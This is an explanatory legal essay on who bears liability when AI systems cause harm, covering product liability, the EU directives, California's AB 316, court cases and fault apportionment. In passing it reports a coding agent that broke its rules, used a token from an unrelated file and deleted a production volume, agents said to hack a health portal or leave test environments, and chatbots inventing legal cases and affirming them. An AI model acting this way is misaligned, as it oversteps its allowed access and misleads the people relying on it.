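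This is a serious worry about the size of awards, but a weaker objection to asking whether the manufacturer could have prevented the ten deaths without losing the benefit. Restricting Autopilot to highways might have prevented several of those deaths while still saving most of the 100 lives. If the restriction would instead have caused more deaths than it prevented, the risk-utility test should favour the manufacturer.

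### What "Autopilot" and "assistant" promise

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration concluded that the name "Autopilot" is misleading because it suggests that the driver isn't in control. It noted that other companies tended to use words like "assist", which imply that the driver supervises the system. Tesla went further than the name when it stated in a video that the person in the driver's seat was only there for legal reasons. Two days before the crash, Elon Musk predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

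There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video or heard Musk's remarks. Bloom could still consider what Tesla had told the public in assessing whether the danger was obvious, because that depends on what a reasonable person would realise. Tesla objected after the trial that Musk's statements were mostly about future cars and had distracted the jury from the one that crashed.

The evidence that the name confused people was thin. Cummings had no study showing that it did, and in a German survey commissioned by Tesla, only 47 of 675 drivers (about 7%) thought the car could drive itself. But even a small share can be dangerous. If 7% of the drivers of 100,000 cars believed this, 7,000 people would be driving with a false idea of when they needed to pay attention.

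Bystanders usually can't sue over marketing. Bloom dismissed a claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented Autopilot, because Florida law required the victims to have relied on the false statements, and they hadn't. Marketing could affect their case only through what drivers expected and what Tesla needed to warn drivers about. Buyers can sue more directly, and some have sued over Tesla's "self-driving" claims. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports Tesla's objection that there is no evidence all of these buyers saw the statement they are suing over.

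For AI products, "assistant" is a safer name than "autopilot" because it implies that somebody else is in charge. "Copilot", which Microsoft uses, is more ambiguous. It could mean that the user flies the plane, or that someone competent will take over if the user looks away, which is roughly how McGee understood it. The advertising probably matters more than the name. A company that promotes an agent as something to leave running overnight can hardly argue that it expected users to read each command.

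A manufacturer need not warn people about a danger they already know, so a user who has called AI a fallible tool may have weakened their own claim that the developer should have warned them. They may also have weakened a bystander's claim, if it depends on the developer's failure to warn the user. But McGee's testimony suggests that a general admission often won't be enough, because someone can know that an AI makes mistakes without knowing that it might use a token from an unrelated file to delete a database. This argument is much weaker against a claim that the design was defective.

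### Whether a chatbot is a product

A car is clearly a product, but courts have been less sure about software and even less sure about words. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz point out that product liability law developed around physical goods. If an AI system counts only as a service, or its output only as speech, an injured person may have to prove negligence instead, and the developer may have a free speech defence.

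*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early test of product liability for chatbots. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024, following months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as weak age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbots' output was protected speech.

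The companies agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive but don't have to follow it. Its distinction between the app's design and the ideas in its output is also hard to apply to advice. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, a lawyer could describe the problem as a bad idea in the output or as a design that produces confident answers without checking them.

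*Raine v. OpenAI* raises foreseeable misuse more directly. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in California in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. In its November 2025 response, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death and argued that Adam had misused it, partly by getting around its safety measures. Even if he broke the terms of use, a court applying product liability would still have to ask whether OpenAI could have foreseen that a distressed teenager would do so.

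Both cases are relevant because a person came to depend on a chatbot in a way its developer could arguably have predicted. They don't involve automation bias in the usual sense, since nobody had given the teenagers the job of checking the chatbot's work. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz describes a similar lawsuit by Florida's attorney general, which alleges that ChatGPT is addictive and unreliable without meaningful safeguards. The firm notes that suing over the design may also help plaintiffs avoid Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from many claims about what other people post.

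### The European Union's new rules

European Union Directive 2024/2853 treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive continues to cover older products.

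The injured person must prove that a defect in the product caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presents the product, how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and any ability to keep learning. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that it introduces in a later update or causes by failing to supply a necessary security update.

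Under the directive's preamble, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator losing concentration, and a warning cannot by itself make an otherwise defective product safe. The American Law Institute took a similar position on warnings in 1998. A developer who knows that users approve commands without reading them would therefore find it difficult to rely on a warning not to do so. The developer could escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but psychologists have been documenting automation bias since the 1990s.

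Proving a defect in an AI system can be very expensive, so the directive makes it easier in two main ways. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product is defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply. If the case is so complex that the injured person would have excessive difficulty proving that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, the court must presume whichever of these they have shown to be likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

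Courts can reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, but not because a third party also contributed. Under this rule, Tesla would have owed Angulo the full $70 million rather than 33% of it, and would then have had to try to recover some of the money from McGee. This protects bystanders when a careless user can't pay, but makes the manufacturer pay much more for the user's carelessness.

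The directive would do little for the victims of an outage like the one at PocketOS. Only people can claim, not companies. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not for property used exclusively for work or data used professionally. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't qualify. Neither PocketOS's booking records nor a traveller's ruined weekend would have supported a claim. If the same agent had deleted somebody's family photographs, that person might have had one.

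It is also uncertain whether the directive covers bad advice. Its preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021 the European Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer would say that the answer was only information, while the user would say that the software was defective because it generated the answer. Courts would not have to accept the user's argument, but it seems stronger than the newspaper reader's, because a wrong answer can result from a defect in the software, while the newspaper's mistake did not result from a defect in its paper or ink.

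A separate AI Liability Directive might have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make it easier to sue over AI under national laws that require fault, including for losses that product liability excludes. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with such losses must therefore rely on contracts or national law, which varies by member state.

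### Lawsuits as American AI policy

The Trump administration would rather control AI companies through lawsuits than through new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also prefers existing liability law. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and fix any harm.

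Product liability is attractive because officials don't have to predict which safeguards will work. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to find out for itself, and it usually knows more about its product than a regulator does. But this works only if victims can win in court. A company has much less reason to prevent a harm that the law doesn't cover, or one that costs each victim too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

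Several experts doubt that existing law covers AI agents well enough. The main federal law on hacking requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent breaks into a system nobody told it to enter. It is also unclear whether the company that built the model or the business that used it should be responsible for the break-in. According to Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

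Weil's warning is most convincing when everyone has been reasonably careful. If a developer skipped obvious tests, a victim could sue for negligence whether or not anybody committed a crime. But if the developer did everything a reasonable company would do and the agent still caused damage in a new way, the victim can't recover for negligence. Product liability might help if the victim can identify a safer design. But American courts generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, and much of the damage that software agents can do is financial.

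The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, is one of several proposals in Congress to close these gaps. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let individuals and state attorneys general sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. A deployer that substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it could be liable as if it were the developer. Courts in other states would no longer have to decide whether an app is a product, as was argued in *Garcia*, but they would still have to decide whether a design that depends on human checking is reasonable.

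Two newer proposals deal with agents more directly. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they did not take reasonable steps to restrict their models' ability to hack. That would help the victims of a break-in, but not somebody whose agent deletes files it already has permission to delete. Representative Lori Trahan's draft goes further by making developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. A victim would no longer have to prove that the developer should have foreseen careless users or chosen a safer design. Developers would then have a reason to reduce over-reliance by any method that costs less than the accidents, including methods that no court would have thought to require.

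## Two defences: "the AI did it" and "I only used a tool"

Product liability is mainly a way to sue developers. Many victims will instead sue the business or professional who used the AI, and will usually have to prove *negligence*, which means showing that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take that care and so caused the harm. A company might reply that the AI acted by itself, so nobody at the company did anything wrong. A professional might reply that the AI was only a tool, which they were entitled to trust. These defences rest on opposite descriptions of AI, but courts have been unsympathetic to both.

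### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars the first defence, "the AI did it". Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

Defendants keep their other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The table shows how the law would probably treat some of the arguments PocketOS could have made if a car rental firm had sued it in California over the deleted bookings.

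| PocketOS's argument | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Cursor decided to delete the volume by itself, so we aren't liable | No |
| The bookings would have been lost that day anyway | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have foreseen that an agent would go looking for a token | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| Railway should have made it clear what the token could do | Yes, as evidence of someone else's fault |

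The law deliberately allows an argument about foreseeability that relies on nearly the same facts as the forbidden one. The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI behaved, according to Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), and the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify what defendants could still present. PocketOS could therefore describe everything Cursor did, but it couldn't argue that Cursor's independence was enough to excuse PocketOS.

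AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable. The rental firm would still have to prove that PocketOS was careless, or rely on some other legal claim. If every company involved had taken reasonable care, the firm could lose even if no one blamed the AI. Mondaq's legal commentary *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

The law may have been aimed at a defence that hardly existed. The Senate's analysts found no example of a defendant using it successfully. The law could still matter in jury trials, since over a third of the mock jurors studied by Nguyen and colleagues assigned some fault to an AI when they were allowed to. In California, a judge can stop a company's lawyer from encouraging jurors to do this. But the law doesn't determine who bears the share of fault that jurors might have given the AI, and the company can still argue that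 the user or the victim deserves it.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The Senate's analysts mention only one attempt at the defence, which was made in Canada. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying their ticket. It also linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow the discount after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied for the discount on time, but did not receive it.

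In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". That would have been a strange argument even if Moffatt had been talking to a human employee. Rivers wrote that the airline's position amounted to claiming that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The case became famous because those words were attributed to Air Canada itself, including by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *AI and Liability* (2026) and by the Senate's analysts.

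Rivers rejected this defence without relying on a theory of AI. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the company had to take reasonable care that the information there was accurate. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, or to check them against each other.

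The decision is weak authority. The tribunal handles small claims and isn't a court, and the legal scholar Steve Hedley, in an email headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Hedley, 2024), called the problem "only rather superficially analyzed". Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers didn't have to decide how much testing would have been enough. An airline might test its chatbot on 10,000 questions about fares and correct the five wrong answers it finds, only for the chatbot to give a customer a sixth. The airline could fairly claim to have taken reasonable care, and if it had, the customer would lose a negligence case despite having done nothing wrong. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (Hawthorne), the lawyer Donald Hawthorne suggests more generally that negligence may not be an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't remove the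 risk that agents harm third parties.

### Google's AI Overviews

A regional court in Munich gave much fuller reasons in a case involving a bigger company, Google. Its judgment of 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. Someone had searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, including subscription traps. Google's AI had connected the publisher with unrelated companies. None of the linked pages made that connection, and one cited article didn't mention the publisher.

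German courts normally require a search engine operator to act only after someone points out an obvious violation, because the operator can't investigate every page it links to and the internet would be hard to use without search. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews. The overview had its own wording and structure, and it made claims that its sources didn't. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Google could also compare an overview with its sources, and people could search the web well without overviews. The court therefore treated the overview as Google's own statement.

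Google's lawyers also argued that users could check the links and usually knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but did not think it excused Google. A newspaper can be liable for a false headline even if the article inside would have corrected it, because some people read only the headline. The overview likewise gave a complete answer with no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that if users had to check every link anyway, overviews would be much less useful than Google had argued.

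That last argument is a strong reply to any company that sells an AI as a way to avoid reading and then blames people for not reading. It is strongest when the victim is not the user. The publisher was harmed by what other people believed about it, and had no say in whether they checked. If a user had been harmed by relying on an overview, for example by ignoring a genuine bill, Google could more plausibly ask a court to reduce the compensation because the user had been careless.

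Google also invoked freedom of expression. The court gave this argument little weight because the overview came from an algorithm and did not express anybody's convictions. That reasoning is consistent with treating the overview as Google's own statement, because a company can be responsible for words that nobody there believes, as it is when a careless employee puts the wrong price in an advertisement.

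The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. It is an interim order not to repeat the claims and doesn't award damages. The court left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publisher had already complained by email and through Google's online form. Google said it would appeal, according to the news report *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes similar decisions in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice may hear an appeal in the Hamm case.

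Whether a complaint is necessary matters a great deal in practice. Schneier estimates that AI Overviews produce 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of 10% and five trillion searches a year. The estimate is too high, because Google doesn't show an overview for every search, but even a tenth of that number would be far too many for people to review. Very few of these errors would lead to a complaint, so Google could manage a duty to correct overviews after complaints. A duty to get every overview right might force Google to withdraw them for searches about people and companies, which some of those people and companies would welcome.

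### The FTC chairman's hammer

The most direct official US statement on whether AI agents act for themselves came from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, someone asked him about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health portal. He promised to keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing of these tools" and rejected the idea that they "have wills and desires of their own". He said that in many cases where companies had reported that agents broke loose, the records would show that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". He concluded that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct." Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes the remarks at length.

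This argument is persuasive when somebody asked for the harm. If an engineer tells an agent to hack a website and it does, calling the agent "rogue" is silly. The argument is less helpful for PocketOS, where nobody asked for a deletion. The agent broke the written rules it had been given and, when it got stuck, looked for another way to proceed, which a simple tool like a hammer doesn't do.

In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) gives a better reason to look for people behind such an agent. Cursor broke its rules but never exceeded the access that people had given it. Someone chose the model, issued the credentials and decided which actions needed approval. An agent may choose its own steps, but it usually relies on people for the access to carry them out. Even when an agent breaks into a system that nobody gave it access to, somebody put it on a network from which it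 could try.

Ferguson's comparison could also help developers, because the person holding the hammer is usually the customer. In 2024 Ferguson opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, arguing that other people's possible misuse of a general-purpose tool shouldn't make its developer liable. The FTC set the settlement aside in December 2025. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) traces this history and reports that the FTC is nonetheless investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. These positions are compatible when a developer was running the agents itself, because it both made the hammer and swung it. They are harder to apply to an ordinary customer whose agent does something neither customer nor developer wanted. Brinsa points out that the chairman's remarks are not law.

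### Why an AI agent isn't a legal agent

Since long before AI, "agent" has been a legal term for somebody who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the *principal*, and under that person's control. A lawyer who negotiates a sale for a client is an agent, and so is a shop assistant. The agent owes the principal loyalty and can be sued for breaking that duty. The American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law therefore excludes computer programs, which it treats as instruments of the people who use them. An AI can't legally agree to anything and has no money to pay damages.

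Programs can still make contracts that bind people. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers "electronic agents", including programs used to start a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks the definition is broad enough for modern AI agents, but notes that courts still have to decide when an action is attributable to someone.

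Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent to book a hotel in Paris for under $200 a night. It books a non-refundable room in Paris, Texas. If a human assistant had done this, a court could ask about two kinds of authority:

- *Actual authority* depends on what the customer told the assistant to do, or gave them good reason to think they could do. The customer meant France, so the assistant arguably had no actual authority to book in Texas.
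- *Apparent authority* depends on what the customer led the hotel to believe. If the assistant used the customer's account and credit card, the hotel could reasonably think that the customer wanted the room.

Apparent authority is enough to make the customer pay the hotel. The customer could then try to recover the money from a human assistant, but not from an AI. Either the customer or the hotel must therefore bear the loss, unless one of them has a claim against the developer. Schneier raises this problem about a partnership between Visa and OpenAI to build agents that shop for people, and doubts that anyone would trust such a system unless Visa took responsibility for unwanted purchases.

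In most American states, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's electronic agent can sometimes cancel the contract, if the agent gave them no chance to correct it. This rule protects someone who types 11 rooms instead of one into a hotel's booking system. It probably doesn't help someone whose own agent made the mistake, because it wasn't written for that situation.

A user's permission may not be enough for an agent to act. Baker McKenzie describes a lawsuit by an online marketplace against the developer of an agent that shopped there through customers' accounts, with the customers' permission but without the marketplace's. A federal court temporarily blocked the agent and provisionally rejected the argument that an agent necessarily has the same right to access the site as its user. That order is on hold during an appeal.

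### Treating the AI like an employee

Under *vicarious liability*, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful in hiring and supervising them. Schneier wants the law to treat AI the same way. A company that would be liable for its human writers' mistakes should also be liable for the mistakes of an AI that replaces them. Otherwise, companies could reduce their liability by replacing people with AI.

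Some made-up figures show the danger. A business pays a clerk $50,000 a year and repays customers the $10,000 a year they lose through the clerk's mistakes. An AI would cost $45,000 a year, but its mistakes would cost customers $30,000. If the business is liable for the clerk's mistakes but not the AI's, switching to the AI will save it $15,000 a year and leave customers with $30,000 a year in unrepaid losses. If it is liable for both, the AI will cost it $75,000 a year and the clerk $60,000, so it will keep the clerk.

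The main problem with the analogy is that an employer usually answers for an employee's wrong, such as carelessness, and an AI can't be careless in the legal sense because it owes nobody a duty of care. A court could get around this by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have been careless. An engineer who found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a volume without checking its contents clearly would have been. The test is less fair to an AI that makes fewer but odder mistakes. If a translator makes ten ordinary mistakes in a long manual and an AI makes only one, but one that no competent translator would make, only the AI's mistake would look careless, even though the AI did the better job.

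Businesses could also object that AI is more like an outside contractor. A company that hires an electrician isn't usually liable for the electrician's carelessness, partly because it doesn't control how they work. Similarly, PocketOS couldn't retrain Claude. But victims can sue an electrician, who often has insurance. An AI has no legal identity or insurance, so treating it as a contractor would leave the victim with nobody to sue unless the AI's developer took the contractor's place.

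An employer might also argue that the AI went beyond its job. English courts rejected this argument in 1862. A London bus company had told its drivers not to obstruct rival buses, but one driver did and caused an accident. The company was liable because the driver was still doing his job, however badly. PocketOS's written rules for Cursor resemble the bus company's instructions, and Cursor was still trying to fix the login problem when it deleted the volume. Under the employer analogy, those rules wouldn't have protected PocketOS.

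Such strict liability is much harder to justify for somebody at home who asks an agent to tidy up a shared family folder. They make no profit from the agent, probably have no insurance for it, and know little about how it works. The employer analogy is a good reason to make businesses liable to outsiders for the AI they use, but a poor guide to how a business and a developer should share the cost. An employee normally has one employer, whereas the business controls an AI's access and the developer controls most of its behaviour.

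### Reasonable care

An employer can be vicariously liable even if it was careful, but most claims against an individual user depend on whether the user took *reasonable care*. This is the care a sensible person would take in the same circumstances. The law compares professionals with competent members of their profession, so a surgeon has to meet the standard of a competent surgeon.

When a user says "I trusted it", a court wants to know whether a careful person in their position would have trusted the AI too. That depends on how often the AI is wrong, how bad an error could be, and how easily the user could find it, which are much the same things that determine the value of a check. Sincerity doesn't help a professional whose trust was careless. Calling the AI a tool doesn't help much either, since a carpenter also has to use a saw carefully.

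Trust is sometimes reasonable. A doctor doesn't repeat every blood test by hand, because laboratories calibrate their machines and the doctor has no better way to measure potassium. Evidence about the machine, gathered by people whose job is to check it, justifies the trust. Someone who relies on a general chatbot in the same way usually has no such evidence.

Common practice isn't always a defence. In a 1932 American case, *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but the court held that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If every accountant stopped reading AI-written tax returns, a court could still find them all careless. The case could also count against people who refuse to use AI once it is plainly safer than working without it.

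### Lawyers and invented cases

The clearest examples of professionals trusting AI too much come from law. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over an injury. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and it produced several court decisions that didn't exist. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and got the reply that it was. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the court filing without checking the cases.

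In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty. Schwartz had thought of ChatGPT as something like a search engine and had not realised that it could invent cases. Castel did not object to lawyers using reliable AI for help, but lawyers have to make sure that their filings are accurate, and these two had stood by the invented cases after the airline and the court questioned them. Castel indicated that the case would have looked quite different if they had admitted the mistake promptly.

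In 2023 a lawyer could perhaps claim to be surprised that AI makes things up. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since collected court decisions from around the world about material invented by AI, and by the spring of 2026 he had more than 1,000. Many involve people without a lawyer, whom courts often treat more gently. The total leaves out any invented material that nobody noticed.

Penalties for lawyers have grown. In a California dispute with the insurer State Farm in May 2025, a retired judge overseeing part of the case ordered two law firms to pay about $31,100. One lawyer had used AI to write an outline, and colleagues at the other firm had turned it into a legal brief without checking its citations. The retired judge found the brief persuasive enough to look up the cases, and discovered that some didn't exist. In July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco in Alabama removed three lawyers from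 a case because fines did not seem to be deterring anyone. Only one of them had used ChatGPT, but the other two had put their names on the work without checking it.

In an English case from June 2025, a solicitor filed a document with 45 citations in a claim against a Qatari bank, and 18 of the citations were to cases that didn't exist. The client had done the research using AI, and the solicitor had relied on it, although catching such mistakes is normally the lawyer's job.

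Courts find these cases easy because a lawyer can check a citation in minutes, using databases that don't depend on the AI, and has personally vouched for the document. Citing an invented case is also indisputably an error. Few other professionals who rely on AI can check its work so easily, so it would be a mistake to apply the lawyers' standard to everyone.

### Clinicians who follow or override AI

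Doctors have a harder problem because neither following the AI nor overruling it clearly protects them from blame. If the AI misses a tumour and the doctor agrees with it, the patient can complain that the doctor should have looked harder. But if the AI finds the tumour and the doctor overrules it, the patient's lawyer can show the jury a computer image with the tumour circled.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested both situations in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They asked 1,334 American adults to imagine a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows the approximate share of participants who sided with the patient.

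| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Participants were much less sympathetic when the radiologist had disagreed with a correct AI, but the radiologist got no statistically clear benefit when the AI had made the same mistake. Jurors can reasonably count the AI's warning against the radiologist, because it was one more reason to look again, but it is a weak reason if the AI constantly gives false alarms. Participants were more forgiving when they also learned how often the AI's alarms were false, though mainly in the brain bleed case.

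This matters because a jury only sees the case that went wrong. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, and only ten of those patients are ill. The radiologist correctly dismisses 89 of the 90 false alarms, but also dismisses one of the ten real cases. That patient sues, and the jury sees a radiologist who ignored a correct warning, not the 89 people who avoided unnecessary tests and worry. A radiologist who wants to stay out of court might start ordering a follow-up for every patient the AI flags. The AI would then be making the decisions, although people would still call it a tool.

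An earlier experiment suggests that following an AI's advice is safest when the advice is also standard practice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) surveyed 2,000 American adults about a doctor whose patient came to harm. When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice and giving standard treatment did not protect doctors in the same way.

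Both studies have the usual limits of vignettes. In a real malpractice trial, the radiologist's lawyer can call an expert witness to discuss false alarms. A doctor who wrote down at the time why they disagreed with the AI would have a much better defence than one who just clicked "dismiss".

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is meant to make sure in advance that people supervise AI properly. Its oversight duties apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that sort job applications, assess people's credit or form part of certain medical devices. A coding agent like Cursor wouldn't normally count as one.

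Article 14 mainly concerns design. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

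Under Article 26, a business that deploys a system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor how the system works, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious enough risk.

For uses such as hiring and credit, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, they moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. They agreed to the delay mainly because the technical standards companies were meant to follow weren't ready.

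Making people aware of automation bias probably won't achieve much by itself. In the aviation experiment by Skitka and colleagues, training about the bias reduced one kind of error but not the other. The Act also generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, for certain remote identification systems such as facial recognition. In the same aviation experiment, a second crew member made no difference. Two people who check separately may do better than two who share a cockpit, but not if each assumes that the other will look carefully.

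European data protection law deals with the same problem by looking at how people use an AI's output. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. In 2023, the European Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores and left lending decisions to banks. The court held that calculating the score can itself be such a decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A business therefore can't avoid the restriction just by having an employee pass on the computer's answer. The AI Act has no such rule for an overseer who approves everything.

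### Protecting people or preparing someone to blame

An oversight duty protects people if it leads a business to give reviewers what they need to catch errors. It can also make the reviewer a moral crumple zone. A business might train an employee for a day, record that they have the authority to reject the AI's decisions, and then give them 40 job applications an hour to review. If the AI is later found to have rejected qualified applicants for months, the business can use the record of that training and authority to blame the employee for not stopping it.

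Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act put the legal duty on the provider and the deployer, not on that reviewer. Regulators can fine companies that breach these articles up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (the limit is lower for small companies). An employer could still discipline the reviewer, and colleagues or newspapers could still blame them. The Act also doesn't create a right to compensation, so a rejected applicant would have to rely on other law, such as national rules against discrimination.

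The duty's practical effect will depend on how regulators interpret "the necessary support". If a short course and a button marked "reject" are enough, the duty will mostly produce evidence against reviewers, but if support includes enough time and some information that doesn't come from the AI, the same article gives them a defence. The lawyers in *Mata* had days to look up a handful of cases in a library or database. A reviewer with 90 seconds per applicant and only the AI's summary to read could point to the employer's hourly target as evidence that it never gave them a real chance to disagree.

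## Rules for dividing responsibility, worked through with numbers

When an AI harms someone, several people and companies could often have prevented it. Lawyers and economists have proposed competing rules for dividing the cost among these parties. The choice of rule can change how much the victim receives by tens of thousands of dollars, particularly if one of the parties has no money.

### How percentages of fault become money

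Suppose an AI agent causes a $100,000 loss, and a jury divides the fault between the victim, the user and the company that built and deployed the agent. Under *comparative negligence*, the victim's compensation is reduced in proportion to their own fault, so a victim who is 10% at fault can recover at most $90,000. Under *contributory negligence*, which a few American states keep, a victim with any fault at all recovers nothing. Many states have chosen a compromise, in which the victim recovers nothing once their fault reaches 50% or 51%.

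The law also has to determine who bears the loss when a defendant can't pay. Under *several liability*, each defendant owes only their own share, so the victim goes without any share that isn't paid. Under *joint and several liability* (joint liability for short), the victim can collect the full compensation from any defendant who was at fault. That defendant can then try to recover the other defendants' shares, but will get little from any who are bankrupt.

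The table applies these rules to three ways that mock jurors redistributed the AI's 15% of the fault: giving it all to the company, splitting it proportionally among everyone else, or raising the combined share of the victim and the user by more than 15 percentage points.

| Fault (victim / company / user) | Everyone can pay | User can't pay, several liability | User can't pay, joint liability | Contributory negligence |
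|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 55% / 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 | $0 |
| 11.8% / 47.1% / 41.2% | $88,200 | $47,100 | $88,200 | $0 |
| 25% / 30% / 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 | $0 |

Joint liability makes the company cover whatever the user can't pay, but it can't restore the $15,000 that the victim loses in the last row because the jury moved 15 points of fault to the victim. This limits how well joint liability can counter blame leakage. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, some of the leaked blame went only to the victim.

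Some states apply joint liability only to a defendant with at least 51% of the fault. In those states, if the user couldn't pay, the company would owe $90,000 in the first row but only $47,100 in the second. About $43,000 would depend on whether the jury assigned the AI's 15 points to the company or divided them among all the parties, and jurors' percentages are much too imprecise to justify that difference.

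Other American laws divide the bankrupt party's share among everyone else, including the victim, in proportion to their fault. With the 10/55/35 split, the company would bear 55/65 of the loss and the victim would receive about $84,600. With 25/30/45, the victim would receive about $54,500. The victim and the company then share the risk that the user can't pay, which seems fairer than putting it all on one of them when both were careless.

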